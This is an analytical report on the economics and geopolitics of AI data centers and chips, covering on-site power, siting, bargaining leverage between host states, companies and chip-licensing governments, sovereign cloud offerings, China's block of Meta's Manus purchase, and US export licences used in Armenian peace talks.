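A data center that runs on its own gas turbines needs spare capacity, because turbines can break down and the data center's demand can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. The extra capacity makes its electricity more expensive than the grid's in most places and requires more turbines, which are scarce.

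The IEA also doubts that on-site gas is still faster for data centers at scale, because turbines are in short supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more optimistic, but their data come largely from sites whose developers got equipment before the backlog reached its present size. Their own interviewees reported a wait of two to three years or more for a large turbine. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, take three to four months but cost considerably more. On-site power probably still saves time for a site of a few hundred megawatts, but it may not for one that needs several gigawatts.

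Pollution is another problem. A gas plant that Google is building for a data center in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. Solar panels with batteries avoid these emissions but need a lot of land, and the developer may need another permit to use it.

American developers had plans for 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, according to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026). Satellite images show only about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Most operators still want a grid connection eventually and use gas until they get one.

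### Do companies build where power comes soonest?

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) forecasts where six American companies, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, will build by 2030. It places more than 90% of their projected AI compute in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Fewer than ten states and countries account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand. If speed mattered most, we would expect companies to spread out more, leaving crowded grids for places with spare power.

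Chen and colleagues measure the strain by dividing the companies' electricity demand in each place by the electricity that the place is likely to generate. They consider the local grid vulnerable when this ratio is above 0.25. Ireland's ratio is near 0.5 in 2030 and Oregon's is above 0.25, while Virginia's is between 0.2 and 0.3. Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.1 because their power systems are much larger.

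Both studies favour Texas for related reasons: it has a large power system and connects new plants quickly. The studies are harder to reconcile on places such as Ireland and Virginia, where Chen and colleagues expect heavy building despite the strain on the grid. This may be because of how Chen and colleagues made their forecast. They had a language model read company reports, policy documents and news, and predict where each company would expand. Places that companies mentioned often and optimistically got a higher probability. They then assigned much of the remaining growth according to where the companies already had data centers. They calculated the strain on the grid only afterwards, so a lack of grid capacity never stops a project in their forecast.

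The Irish figure looks too high for this reason. Signed contracts would bring the share of all Irish data centers to only 31% by 2034, so six companies seem unlikely to reach nearly half by 2030. The forecast is better evidence of where companies want to build than of where they will get power.

Companies do seem to prefer sites near cities. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Companies evidently aren't moving to the remotest places with spare energy, perhaps because those places lack power lines and skilled workers. How soon a site can get power seems to decide the choice among sites that already have most of what a company needs. Countries also need more than electricity. CSIS's *Great Power Competition*, a survey of national electricity strategies by an American think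 tank, judges France's power supply to be very strong but argues that the country also needs advanced chips and a livelier technology industry.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States can't build all the AI infrastructure it needs at home, because its grids are short of capacity and public opposition is growing. They propose a loose coalition of democracies that would approve one another's investments quickly and share the work of building data centers and securing supplies. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

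The financial model ranks the UAE, an autocracy, first, and a company that followed it would build wherever it could get power soonest, whether or not the country was a democracy. The case for the coalition therefore depends on a separate argument, that democracies are more likely to develop AI safely and to admit mistakes. The coalition would also need members such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to shorten their queues for grid connections, which are among the longest in the world.

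## When does a scarce input give a state bargaining power?

A state that can power a data center a year sooner than its rivals has something companies will pay for, and so does a state that can license the chips. How much each state gets in return depends on how well the others could manage without what it supplies. Most of the theory on this kind of bargaining power predates AI chips and comes from studies of German trade in the 1930s, foreign-owned mines and messages between banks.

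### Dependence and outside options

Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state gains power over a trading partner when ending the trade would hurt the partner more. He called this the "influence effect". Nazi Germany had become the main customer for several small countries in south-eastern Europe. Bulgaria, for example, sold much of its exports to Germany, while Germany got only a tiny part of its imports from Bulgaria. Ending the trade would have hurt both countries, but Bulgaria far more. Economists ignored the book at the time, but it has since become central to the study of how states use trade for power (*Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*).

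Hirschman argues that a country depends more on a trading partner the more it gains from the trade and the harder the partner is to replace. A country may gain a great deal from imported chips without depending on any one seller, if another seller offers chips that are just as good.

Hirschman later thought he had made too much of the imbalance. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that the weaker country often gives the relationship more attention because it has more at stake, and that this attention can partly offset its weakness.

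Bargaining theory puts numbers on the same idea. A party's outside option is what it gets if the negotiation fails. The surplus is what the parties gain by making a deal:

Surplus = value of the deal − A's outside option − B's outside option

A's payoff = A's outside option + A's share of the surplus

John Nash showed in 1950 that a few plausible conditions lead to a single division of the surplus, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the two sides are equally strong, each gets half the surplus. Later versions of the theory give a larger share to a side with more bargaining strength, which may come from being able to wait longer.

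Suppose a host can power a 100-megawatt site one year sooner than a company could get power anywhere else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year is worth about $550 million for an American site of that size. If hosting costs nothing and the two sides are equally strong, each gets $275 million. If the company then finds another site that would save it six months, worth $275 million, the gain from choosing the host falls to $275 million and the host's half falls to about $138 million, even though the host's own site is as good as before.

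Events in a third country can therefore change a state's leverage, meaning its ability to win a concession by offering something or threatening to withhold it. The formula's weakness is that bargaining strength is very hard to measure before the deal is done. Outside options are easier to estimate.

### Dividing the value of a year

Most deals over AI infrastructure need the consent of at least three parties: the company, the state that licenses the chips, and the host. If any of them refuses, the site doesn't open early and there is no $550 million to share. For simplicity, we assume that each would get nothing without a deal.

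The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each party what it adds on average across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. The first two to join add nothing, and the last adds the full $550 million. Each party comes last in two orders, so each gets a third, or about $183 million. The licensing state could take its share as investment or political promises instead of money.

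If a second host can offer exactly the same site, the company needs only one of the two. The four parties can join in 24 orders, and a host completes the deal only when the company and the licensing state have already joined and the other host hasn't. That happens in two orders for each host, so each host gets one-twelfth. The company and the licensing state each complete the deal in ten orders, so each gets five-twelfths.

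| Party | One host | Two identical hosts | Two hosts in open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $183 million | $229 million | Shares $550 million with the licensing state |
| Licensing state | $183 million | $229 million | Shares $550 million with the company |
| First host | $183 million | $46 million | $0 |
| Second host | – | $46 million | $0 |

The two hosts together get $92 million, half of what a single host would get. If they negotiated as one party, they would get $183 million, so they have a good reason to cooperate. A third identical host would reduce each host's share to one-thirtieth, or about $18 million.

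A host may not get even $46 million. If the company offers that much to one host, the other would get nothing, so it could offer to accept $40 million. The first host might then accept $30 million. They could keep undercutting each other until neither gains anything from the deal, which leaves the whole $550 million to the company and the licensing state. The Shapley value therefore measures how much a deal depends on each party and does not predict what each will be paid.

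Real hosts have costs and would stop bidding when hosting was no longer profitable. They are also rarely identical. A host that can open a site two months before its closest rival could demand about what those two months are worth, or roughly $120 million if we scale down the Carnegie model's figure for a three-month delay.

The same arithmetic applies to the licensing state. If a second state could supply equally good chips, each supplier's share would fall to one-twelfth. Better chips from Huawei would therefore strengthen the position of countries negotiating with Washington, even if those countries never bought any.

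### After the company has built

A government that has to compete for a project may be in a stronger position once the company has built it. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this the "obsolescing bargain". *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) traces the idea to Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), where it concerned natural resources. Vernon later described the "locational tournaments" in which governments compete for an investment. Once the company has arrived, the winning government starts to ask what the company has done for it lately.

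*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how a host state gains bargaining power over a foreign company. Before investing, the company can go elsewhere, so the host offers generous terms. The company then puts its money into something it can't move, such as a mine. As local firms learn the business, the host needs the foreign company less. If the mine is very profitable, the host may raise taxes or even take it over.

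Vernon's model fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s, although companies had some ways to protect themselves even then. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing.

The model fits manufacturing much less well. Eden and colleagues cite a study of the Mexican car industry which found that the government was strongest before foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted to sell to Mexicans. The companies gained power once they had close ties to local suppliers and dealers, and Mexico still wanted their newer technology. A 1987 study by Stephen Kobrin also found that manufacturers generally kept their bargaining power, especially in high technology. A company can keep its power by continuing to provide new investment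 that the host can't get elsewhere.

Data centers resemble both mines and car factories. The building, cooling system and grid connection can't be moved, but the computing equipment, which is most of the cost, can. Companies replace that equipment every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

For every $100 a company spends to open a site, about $80 goes on equipment. If the site runs for twelve years and the company replaces the equipment every four years at the same price, it will spend another $160. More than 60% of its total spending then comes after the site has opened, and the company can withhold that money if the host treats it badly. The supplier state can also refuse to license the replacement chips.

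Vernon's claim therefore seems about half right for data centers. The host's leverage over the company is greatest just after a delivery of new chips, when the company has most to lose. The host could then probably double the price of electricity without driving the company away. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price would cost an American site less than a one-year delay would, and a replacement site would take about two years to open. The host's leverage declines as the chips age and is lowest just before the next replacement, when the company can let the site run down and send its new chips to another country.

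The chip supplier's leverage is also limited. Companies replace chips mainly because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, and old ones can often keep running. A host that couldn't get new chips would still be able to operate its data centers, but it would fall behind its competitors over several years.

It is also legally harder for hosts to change the terms now than it was in Vernon's day. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, point out that investment treaties now protect companies from unwanted renegotiation, and advise governments to get the first contract right. These treaties wouldn't normally oblige a supplier state to license the next generation of chips, so a host would do well to ask for a commitment on replacement chips before construction starts, while the company and the supplier state still want its consent.

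### Control of a hub

Hirschman and Vernon mostly considered two parties at a time. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) examines whole networks, in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. Companies usually create these hubs for efficiency. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it had about 11,000 members in more than 200 countries. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others and harder to leave.

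A state with power over a network hub can use the hub to collect information about others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal or physical control of a network's hub, as well as laws and agencies that let it use that control. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory, but its financial regulation was fragmented, and it could use SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States could collect information from American internet companies but had no legal means to make them cut off other countries. This kind of power is hard to get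 where there is no hub, as in the oil market, which has many sellers.

AI chips fit the theory well in some ways. TSMC's fabs are a hub, and export licensing gives the United States legal power over the AI chips they make. Licence applications also give the government information about who is buying the chips. The few states that produce advanced chipmaking machines must cooperate to deny them to anyone.

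China's gallium ban shows why enforcement matters. The metal still reached American factories, apparently because China couldn't trace it after the first sale.

A state that controls the supply of new chips mainly controls how fast others can add computing capacity, because data centers that lose access to new chips can still use their old ones. A bank that loses access to SWIFT, by contrast, can no longer send messages through it.

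### Threats and what they cost

A threat to cut off supplies is useful only if the other side believes it. The target has to compare what the concession would cost with what it expects to lose by refusing. It should give in when:

Cost of the concession < probability that the threat is carried out × loss if it is

If losing a licence would cost a host $550 million and the host sees a 30% chance of that happening, it should be willing to give up as much as $165 million to remove the risk. If the host thinks the threat is a bluff, the threat gives the state making it no bargaining power, however large the potential loss.

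How likely a state is to carry out a threat to cut off supply depends largely on how much it would lose by doing so. A ban on chip sales normally costs the seller income, and the seller's government may come under pressure to back down. In a shortage the seller loses much less, because it can sell the same chips to another buyer. South Korea's memory makers, for example, could probably drop a customer in 2026 without losing much revenue. A shortage therefore makes a threat against one buyer more credible and the loss of supply more harmful to that buyer.

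Delaying an approval often has fewer drawbacks for a state than refusing it. By the Carnegie estimate, a three-month delay to a licence or building permit could cost a 100-megawatt site about $178 million, and the company may not be able to tell whether the delay is deliberate.

The long-term damage to the state that cuts off supply is harder to estimate. In 2018 the United States decided to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its suppliers. Farrell and Newman think this led China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips and its need to make its own. Unfulfilled threats can have the same effect. After Western politicians talked in 2014 of excluding Russia from SWIFT, President Putin replied that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were undermining their own power.

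Scholars disagree about how quickly a target can find alternatives. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected imbalances in global networks to shrink as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs tend to reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, though they accept that states will leave once the harms of staying outweigh the benefits. They see allies as the greatest risk to American power, because European countries have hubs of their own or could build credible alternatives. A new chip fab takes several years to build, so a chip supplier can probably use a threat for some time before its target has another source.

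### When existing electricity users lose

The worked example treats the host as a single party, but a government can gain from a deal that leaves its citizens worse off. *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026) models how a large data center affects households and businesses when it joins their power system.

In the model, the power plants can supply exactly what existing users want at a price that covers fuel and the cost of the plants. Then a data center arrives, and new plants take time to build. As an invented example, suppose that each unit of electricity costs $30 to generate and $20 for the plants, so the price is $50. At that price, existing users buy all 100 available units, and the data center wants another 40. The existing users as a group and the data center each buy one unit less for every dollar that the price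 rises.

With only 100 units to share, the price rises to $70. Existing users now buy 80 units and the data center buys 20. Existing users pay $1,600 more for the electricity they still use and lose $200 in benefit from the 20 units they give up. The power company takes in an extra $2,000. A state that owned the power company could compensate its citizens in full and have $200 left over, but customers of a private company have no assurance of compensation.

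In the long run, the data center can pay for 40 units of new capacity. The price then returns to $50 and existing users get their 100 units back. But they lose permanently if the cost of the new plants is added to everybody's bills. They can also lose if the data center leaves before the plants are paid for. Crampes and Estache note that private equity investors, who finance many data centers, often plan to sell within five to seven years.

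Bargaining strength determines who gets the benefit of the new capacity. If a regulator fully protects existing users, the data center and the power company will agree on how much to build and argue only about the price. In the example, the price could range from $50 a unit, if the data center has all the bargaining strength, to $70, if the power company has it all.

The regulator may instead have to negotiate alongside them on behalf of existing users. Each party then gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus, as in Nash's formula. A strong regulator could get existing users lower bills than before the data center came, but a weak or corrupt one could leave them with only their outside option, which is poor for households that can't afford to move.

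Crampes and Estache also find that the government should refuse the data center in some cases, such as when too little of the benefit would stay in the country. Another case is when the data center values electricity so highly that it would outbid existing users altogether. That outcome might be efficient in theory, but few governments could defend it. Refusal may also make sense where many people are poor or lack electricity.

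The model leaves out power lines, pollution and water use, so it could understate the losses. Its short-run prediction agrees with some early evidence. Crampes and Estache cite a study that found data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by about 7% in Virginia, which has an exceptional number of them. In March 2026 seven American technology companies pledged not to pass the cost of powering their data centers on to other customers, but gave no details of how they would do it.

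In many Southeast Asian countries, by contrast, data centers pay on average 7% less for grid electricity than a typical industrial customer. A discount can help a host win a project, but it leaves less money to compensate people whose bills go up.

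## Does hosting a data center or laboratory give a state control of it?

A state that hosts a data center gets firm control of the land and the electricity, but a foreign company usually runs the machines, another government licenses the chips, and a developer abroad may own the models. Governments that give up tax revenue or grid capacity to win a data center often expect some control over it in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues encourage that expectation when they write that host countries "will shape the future of AI", including who controls it.

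### Four kinds of control

The table shows who holds each kind of control in a typical case, where an American company runs a data center abroad with Nvidia chips and American models.

| Control over | Who holds it | What the holder can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and power | Host state | Permit, tax, inspect or shut down the site | The host may be unable to run the machines itself |
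| Operator | The United States, through the parent company; the host, through local staff and subsidiaries | Demand data and records, or order the company to drop a customer | The two governments' orders may conflict |
| Chips | The United States, through export licences | Refuse new chips and replacements | Installed chips keep running |
| Models | The developer, and the United States as its home state | Update, restrict or withdraw a model | Copies that others have downloaded keep working |

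The host's claim over the operator rests on the territorial principle in international law, which lets a state regulate conduct on its own soil. The American claim rests on the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data on request, even data stored abroad. The American law is the CLOUD Act.

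A legal claim on a company gives a government control only if the government can enforce its orders or the company chooses to cooperate. A claim on a data center operator is still useful, because the operator can keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, check what AI developers say about their use of it, and cut off customers who break the rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, which is more than all of China has.

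The United States has the most control over chips before they are delivered, although its rules also deal with their remote use. Models are the easiest of the four to withhold from a host state, because a developer can keep a model on servers in another country and let customers use it over the internet. The host's data center may then contain no copy of the models its citizens rely on.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

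Richardson and colleagues collected information on 775 planned and working data center projects outside the United States. In mid-2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and found projects in 123. They took their data from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed it by hand.

Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used the reported investment, which totaled $360 billion, as a rough measure of compute. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

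| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects' value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total value. Their share of the value may be higher, because over a third of it had no known operator. Some planned projects had probably not announced one yet. Among projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, American companies ran three-quarters by value.

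They also write that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but this includes Chinese companies' data centers in China. Without those, the foreign share is about 49%. Local companies are known to run only a small part of what governments often present as national infrastructure.

Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim legal power over. They start with Synergy Research Group's estimate that 54% of data center capacity is in the United States. They then add American operators' 48% share of the other 46%, or 22 points, for a total of 76%. If they use the American share of AI projects instead, the total is 80%.

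The 80% figure combines different measures, because Synergy's 54% covers data centers of every kind. The United States had about 75% of high-performance AI compute in 2025 and China had 14%, leaving 11% for all other countries. If American companies run 56% of that 11%, American legal reach covers about 81% of the world total. This is close to the original estimate, but only six percentage points of it are abroad, compared with 26 before. American operators abroad therefore seem to add fairly little to Washington's reach over AI compute worldwide, even though they may run most of the AI compute in a particular host country.

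Richardson and colleagues think these claims could be the second most far-reaching American lever over AI abroad, after export controls on chips. Unlike a refusal to license new chips, an order to an operator can affect chips that are already running. Richardson and colleagues also expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host governments over using such orders.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) split control of compute into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. They counted the "cloud regions" (clusters of large, connected data centers) of nine large cloud providers that together have roughly 70% of the world market.

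ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models, not training them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies operated 87 of the AI regions. The United States had 26 regions, so at least 61 of the American-run ones were in other countries.

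The European Union had 27 AI regions on its territory, slightly more than the United States. But this count ignores the size of the regions, and the EU has a far smaller share of AI compute. When Hawkins and colleagues also require a domestic cloud company, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Their census leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably makes some countries look more dependent than they are. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips.

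Hawkins and colleagues think different levels suit different governments. Hosting data centers can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but it also uses the country's electricity, water and land. A government that mainly wants to keep foreign authorities away from its citizens' data would do better to look at who owns the provider.

### What a host can and can't do

A host can tax a data center, refuse it permits, inspect it, require a local partner or cut off its power. About 12% of the projects in Richardson and colleagues' sample ran into delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, and politics and regulation in the host country were among the most common reasons. In the Netherlands, where environmental rules repeatedly held up planning, a quarter of the projects had setbacks. But a rule that delays every project gives a government leverage only if it can offer to speed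 one up in return for something.

Inspectors can enter the building and count the machines, but they can't easily see what the machines are doing. Microsoft, for example, lets some customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so even Microsoft can't read their data. A host state would learn more from the operator's records of its customers and how much compute they use. Cruzes says operational control requires continuous monitoring of computing, power and cooling, and a host could ask for access to the monitoring data before it approves a site.

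A local partner gives the host state a company that is subject to its law and has staff who know how to run the system. France has two such partnerships. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT companies, runs one built on Microsoft's. Both have sought France's highest security certification, which requires that data stay under European law.

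If a host state cut off a data center's power, it would immediately stop the operator's income from the site. It would also cut off any local hospitals, banks or ministries that use the site, and the company might send its next chips elsewhere. A government can also take over a company on its soil, as the Dutch government temporarily did with the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. But a host that seized a data center would get the chips inside with no assurance of spare parts, software support or replacements.

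No host can replace the chips without the supplier state's consent. In the 775-site review, every AI project that disclosed its processors used American designs. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export controls on Nvidia chips long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

Hosts can't update a foreign company's models either. OpenAI doesn't let customers retrain its proprietary models independently or inspect how they work. A host can partly protect itself by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, but the developer may decide not to release the next version.

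### Do "sovereign" data centers deserve the name?

Many companies now sell data centers and cloud services as "sovereign", meaning that they give a country more control over its own AI. Meinhardt and colleagues report that this business brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, and they found Nvidia-backed "AI factories" in 25 countries by June 2026. Nvidia usually works with a national telecoms company, which runs the site under local law.

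Hosting keeps citizens' data and government records in the country, and gives AI chips for the first time to some local developers who had been "at the back of the line". Having a local company run the site also removes the legal claim that a foreign government would have over a foreign operator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree, and that no state can have full domestic control, access to the most advanced AI and a consistent policy all at once. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that countries behind the technological frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from owning it.

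Critics call the label "sovereignty washing". Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* describes big technology companies as selling "sovereignty as a service", which leaves the buyer dependent on the seller. A country that builds everything around Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite much of its code to switch to another maker. Nvidia's most capable rivals are also American, so switching wouldn't free the country from American export controls.

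Both sides have a point, partly because they are describing different products. Microsoft, Google and Amazon between them offer three kinds of sovereign cloud. In the most basic, the American company owns and runs everything, but it keeps data in the country and gives customers extra technical controls. In a partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu, a local company operates the American technology. A disconnected cloud, mostly for defence and intelligence agencies, runs in a secure building with no link to the American company's global network.

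If Washington ordered American companies to stop serving a country, a cloud run there by one of those companies would probably shut down unless a court intervened. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that they remain exposed to one. A local partner could probably keep its existing system running for a while without updates. A disconnected cloud should last longest, though Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these systems are. None of the three could count on getting new American chips.

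Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from Amazon's global network, and only EU residents operate it, but Amazon still owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that it gives less protection from American law than the French partnerships do.

"Sovereign" therefore seems a fair description of a cloud that a local company runs under local law, when it refers to who can see the data. It misleads buyers who take it to mean that the service could continue indefinitely without American help. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act addresses this ambiguity by setting four tiers, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*.

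Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that governments should pool some of their own compute with other countries, because rules without a fallback "can be disregarded precisely when they matter most". Even a small reserve would improve a host's outside option if it could keep essential services running during a dispute.

### What a state gains by hosting a laboratory

A research laboratory produces trained people, ideas and models, all of which can leave the country more easily than a data center can. Canada supported much of the early research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2013 Google bought the company that Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two of his students at the University of Toronto, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. Canada and Britain kept many of the jobs and much of the expertise, but the work now belonged to companies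 based in the United States.

France has gained its own developer of AI models, the Paris company Mistral, from the foreign laboratories it hosts. Mistral's founders had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta. A host can't plan on such a benefit, but it may be worth more than any condition the host attaches to a laboratory's building permit.

Belgium hosts imec, a research center in Leuven where competing chipmakers test new processes on shared equipment. Belgium could in principle bar a foreign company from the center, but imec relies on business from foreign companies, so a ban would also hurt imec. The company would also keep what its engineers had already learned there.

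China went much further when it stopped Meta from buying Manus, which makes an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. A Chinese team founded Manus, then moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on January 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

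On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement didn't name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. Manus executives had reportedly faced restrictions on leaving China during the review, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026).

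In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes that he believes the block on Meta's purchase of Manus was the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in AI under investment rules that took effect in 2021. Those rules allow the authorities to undo a purchase that gives a foreign investor control of a Chinese business in a key technology. He thinks moving to Singapore didn't help Manus because regulators looked at where its technology, staff and data had come from. Zhou also thinks they worried about strengthening an American competitor. The order did not give these reasons, so they are his informed guess.

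Manus left Meta in August and said it would delete some user data, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*. *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in October from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) identifies the parent as a Beijing company.

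China got what it demanded, even though Manus's headquarters were in Singapore. China's power came from its hold over the people and the technology, and probably also from Meta's and the founders' other interests in China. But the ban came roughly four months after the deal, and it could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned about Manus by then. The ban may also persuade the next Chinese founders to leave earlier, before they have built anything that Beijing wants to keep. Zhou now advises founders to consider from the start where they do their research and how easily key staff can move.

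### Why people and ideas are harder to withhold

A state can withhold a chip by refusing to ship it. Withholding an idea is harder, because it can spread while the original laboratory still has it. The state would have to stop every paper, conversation and departing employee from revealing the idea, and one leak could be enough to spread it. A power cut also takes effect immediately, whereas a ban on research cooperation might do no visible harm for years.

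A democracy can review the sale of a laboratory or restrict exports of particular technologies, but it can't normally stop researchers from resigning and moving abroad. Harsh restrictions would make the country less attractive to the researchers it wants to keep. A laboratory that trains large models also needs chips and power, so a host that lacks them may lose its researchers to a country that has them.

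Access to a finished model is much easier to withhold. If customers use the model over the internet, the developer can cut them off in minutes. Governments that want the best models therefore have to accept terms from a company and, to some extent, from its home state. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 partnerships under OpenAI for Countries, which the company runs in coordination with the US government. Partner governments can adapt OpenAI's models to local languages and needs, and about half the partnerships include data centers under its Stargate project.

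Governments sometimes offer something other than money for access. Iceland provided language data in a partnership to help preserve Icelandic. OpenAI presents the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", but Stargate's first major foreign partner was the UAE, an autocracy that could offer electricity and capital. OpenAI decided on its own to shelve its Stargate project in Britain, even though Britain is a democracy and one of the leading centers of AI research.

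## What does the United States ask for in return for AI chips?

American companies often need their government's permission to export advanced AI chips, and the government has wanted different things in return. It offered Armenia more chips during peace talks with Azerbaijan, and it now expects Malaysian companies to find out who really uses their data centers. Constantin reports in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (2026) that the Emirati company G42 is considering selling a majority stake to American companies so it can keep buying chips.

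### Why a licence is useful in a negotiation

An exporter applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can approve all or part of the sale, refuse it, attach conditions or take a long time to decide. Constantin compares an export licence to a visa, because officials can grant or withhold it without passing a law or spending money.

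The US government gives up little when it approves a sale. Nvidia gets paid, and in a shortage the sale mostly hurts other customers, who have to wait longer. The buyer may gain a great deal, because no other country can supply comparable chips in large numbers.

A licence is most useful in a negotiation when the government might either grant or refuse it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews some applications with a "presumption of denial", so the applicant should expect a refusal. It reviews others case by case, which gives the applicant a reason to offer something in return for approval. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. President Trump had already announced that he would allow such sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according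 to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

The US government can also keep asking for things after the first delivery, because a buyer that breaks the conditions of one licence may not get replacement chips.

### Chips in the Armenian peace talks

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for decades over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2025 their leaders initialled a preliminary peace agreement after the White House intervened. Robbie Whelan, citing people involved in the talks, reported in the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that American negotiators had used the promise of Nvidia chips to help bring about the agreement.

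According to Constantin, the United States offered to approve larger chip purchases for a data center project in Armenia. The developer, Nvidia-backed Firebird, opened a site in the town of Hrazdan in August 2026. According to later coverage of the Journal's report, the proposed project would cost about $5 billion and use about 70,000 Nvidia processors. If each processor needs as much power as a chip at OpenAI's Abilene site, together they will draw about 140 megawatts.

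Kristina Kvien, a former US ambassador, told the Wall Street Journal that the Nvidia part of the offer was a very important piece of the puzzle, according to Aravot's *Wall Street Journal. ԱՄՆ-ն Nvidia-ի առաջատար AI չիպերի հասանելիության խոստումն օգտագործել է* (2026). Rev Lebaredian, a senior Nvidia executive of Armenian descent, told the paper that Nvidia's presence in Armenia helps create the conditions for peace. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that view, since it needs licences for many other countries.

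There is good evidence that chips were part of the bargain, but much weaker evidence of how much they mattered. The settlement also involves plans for railways, roads and pipelines between Azerbaijan and Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan separated from the rest of the country by Armenian territory. Armenia had strong reasons of its own to want peace, and nobody has shown that it would have refused the agreement without the chips.

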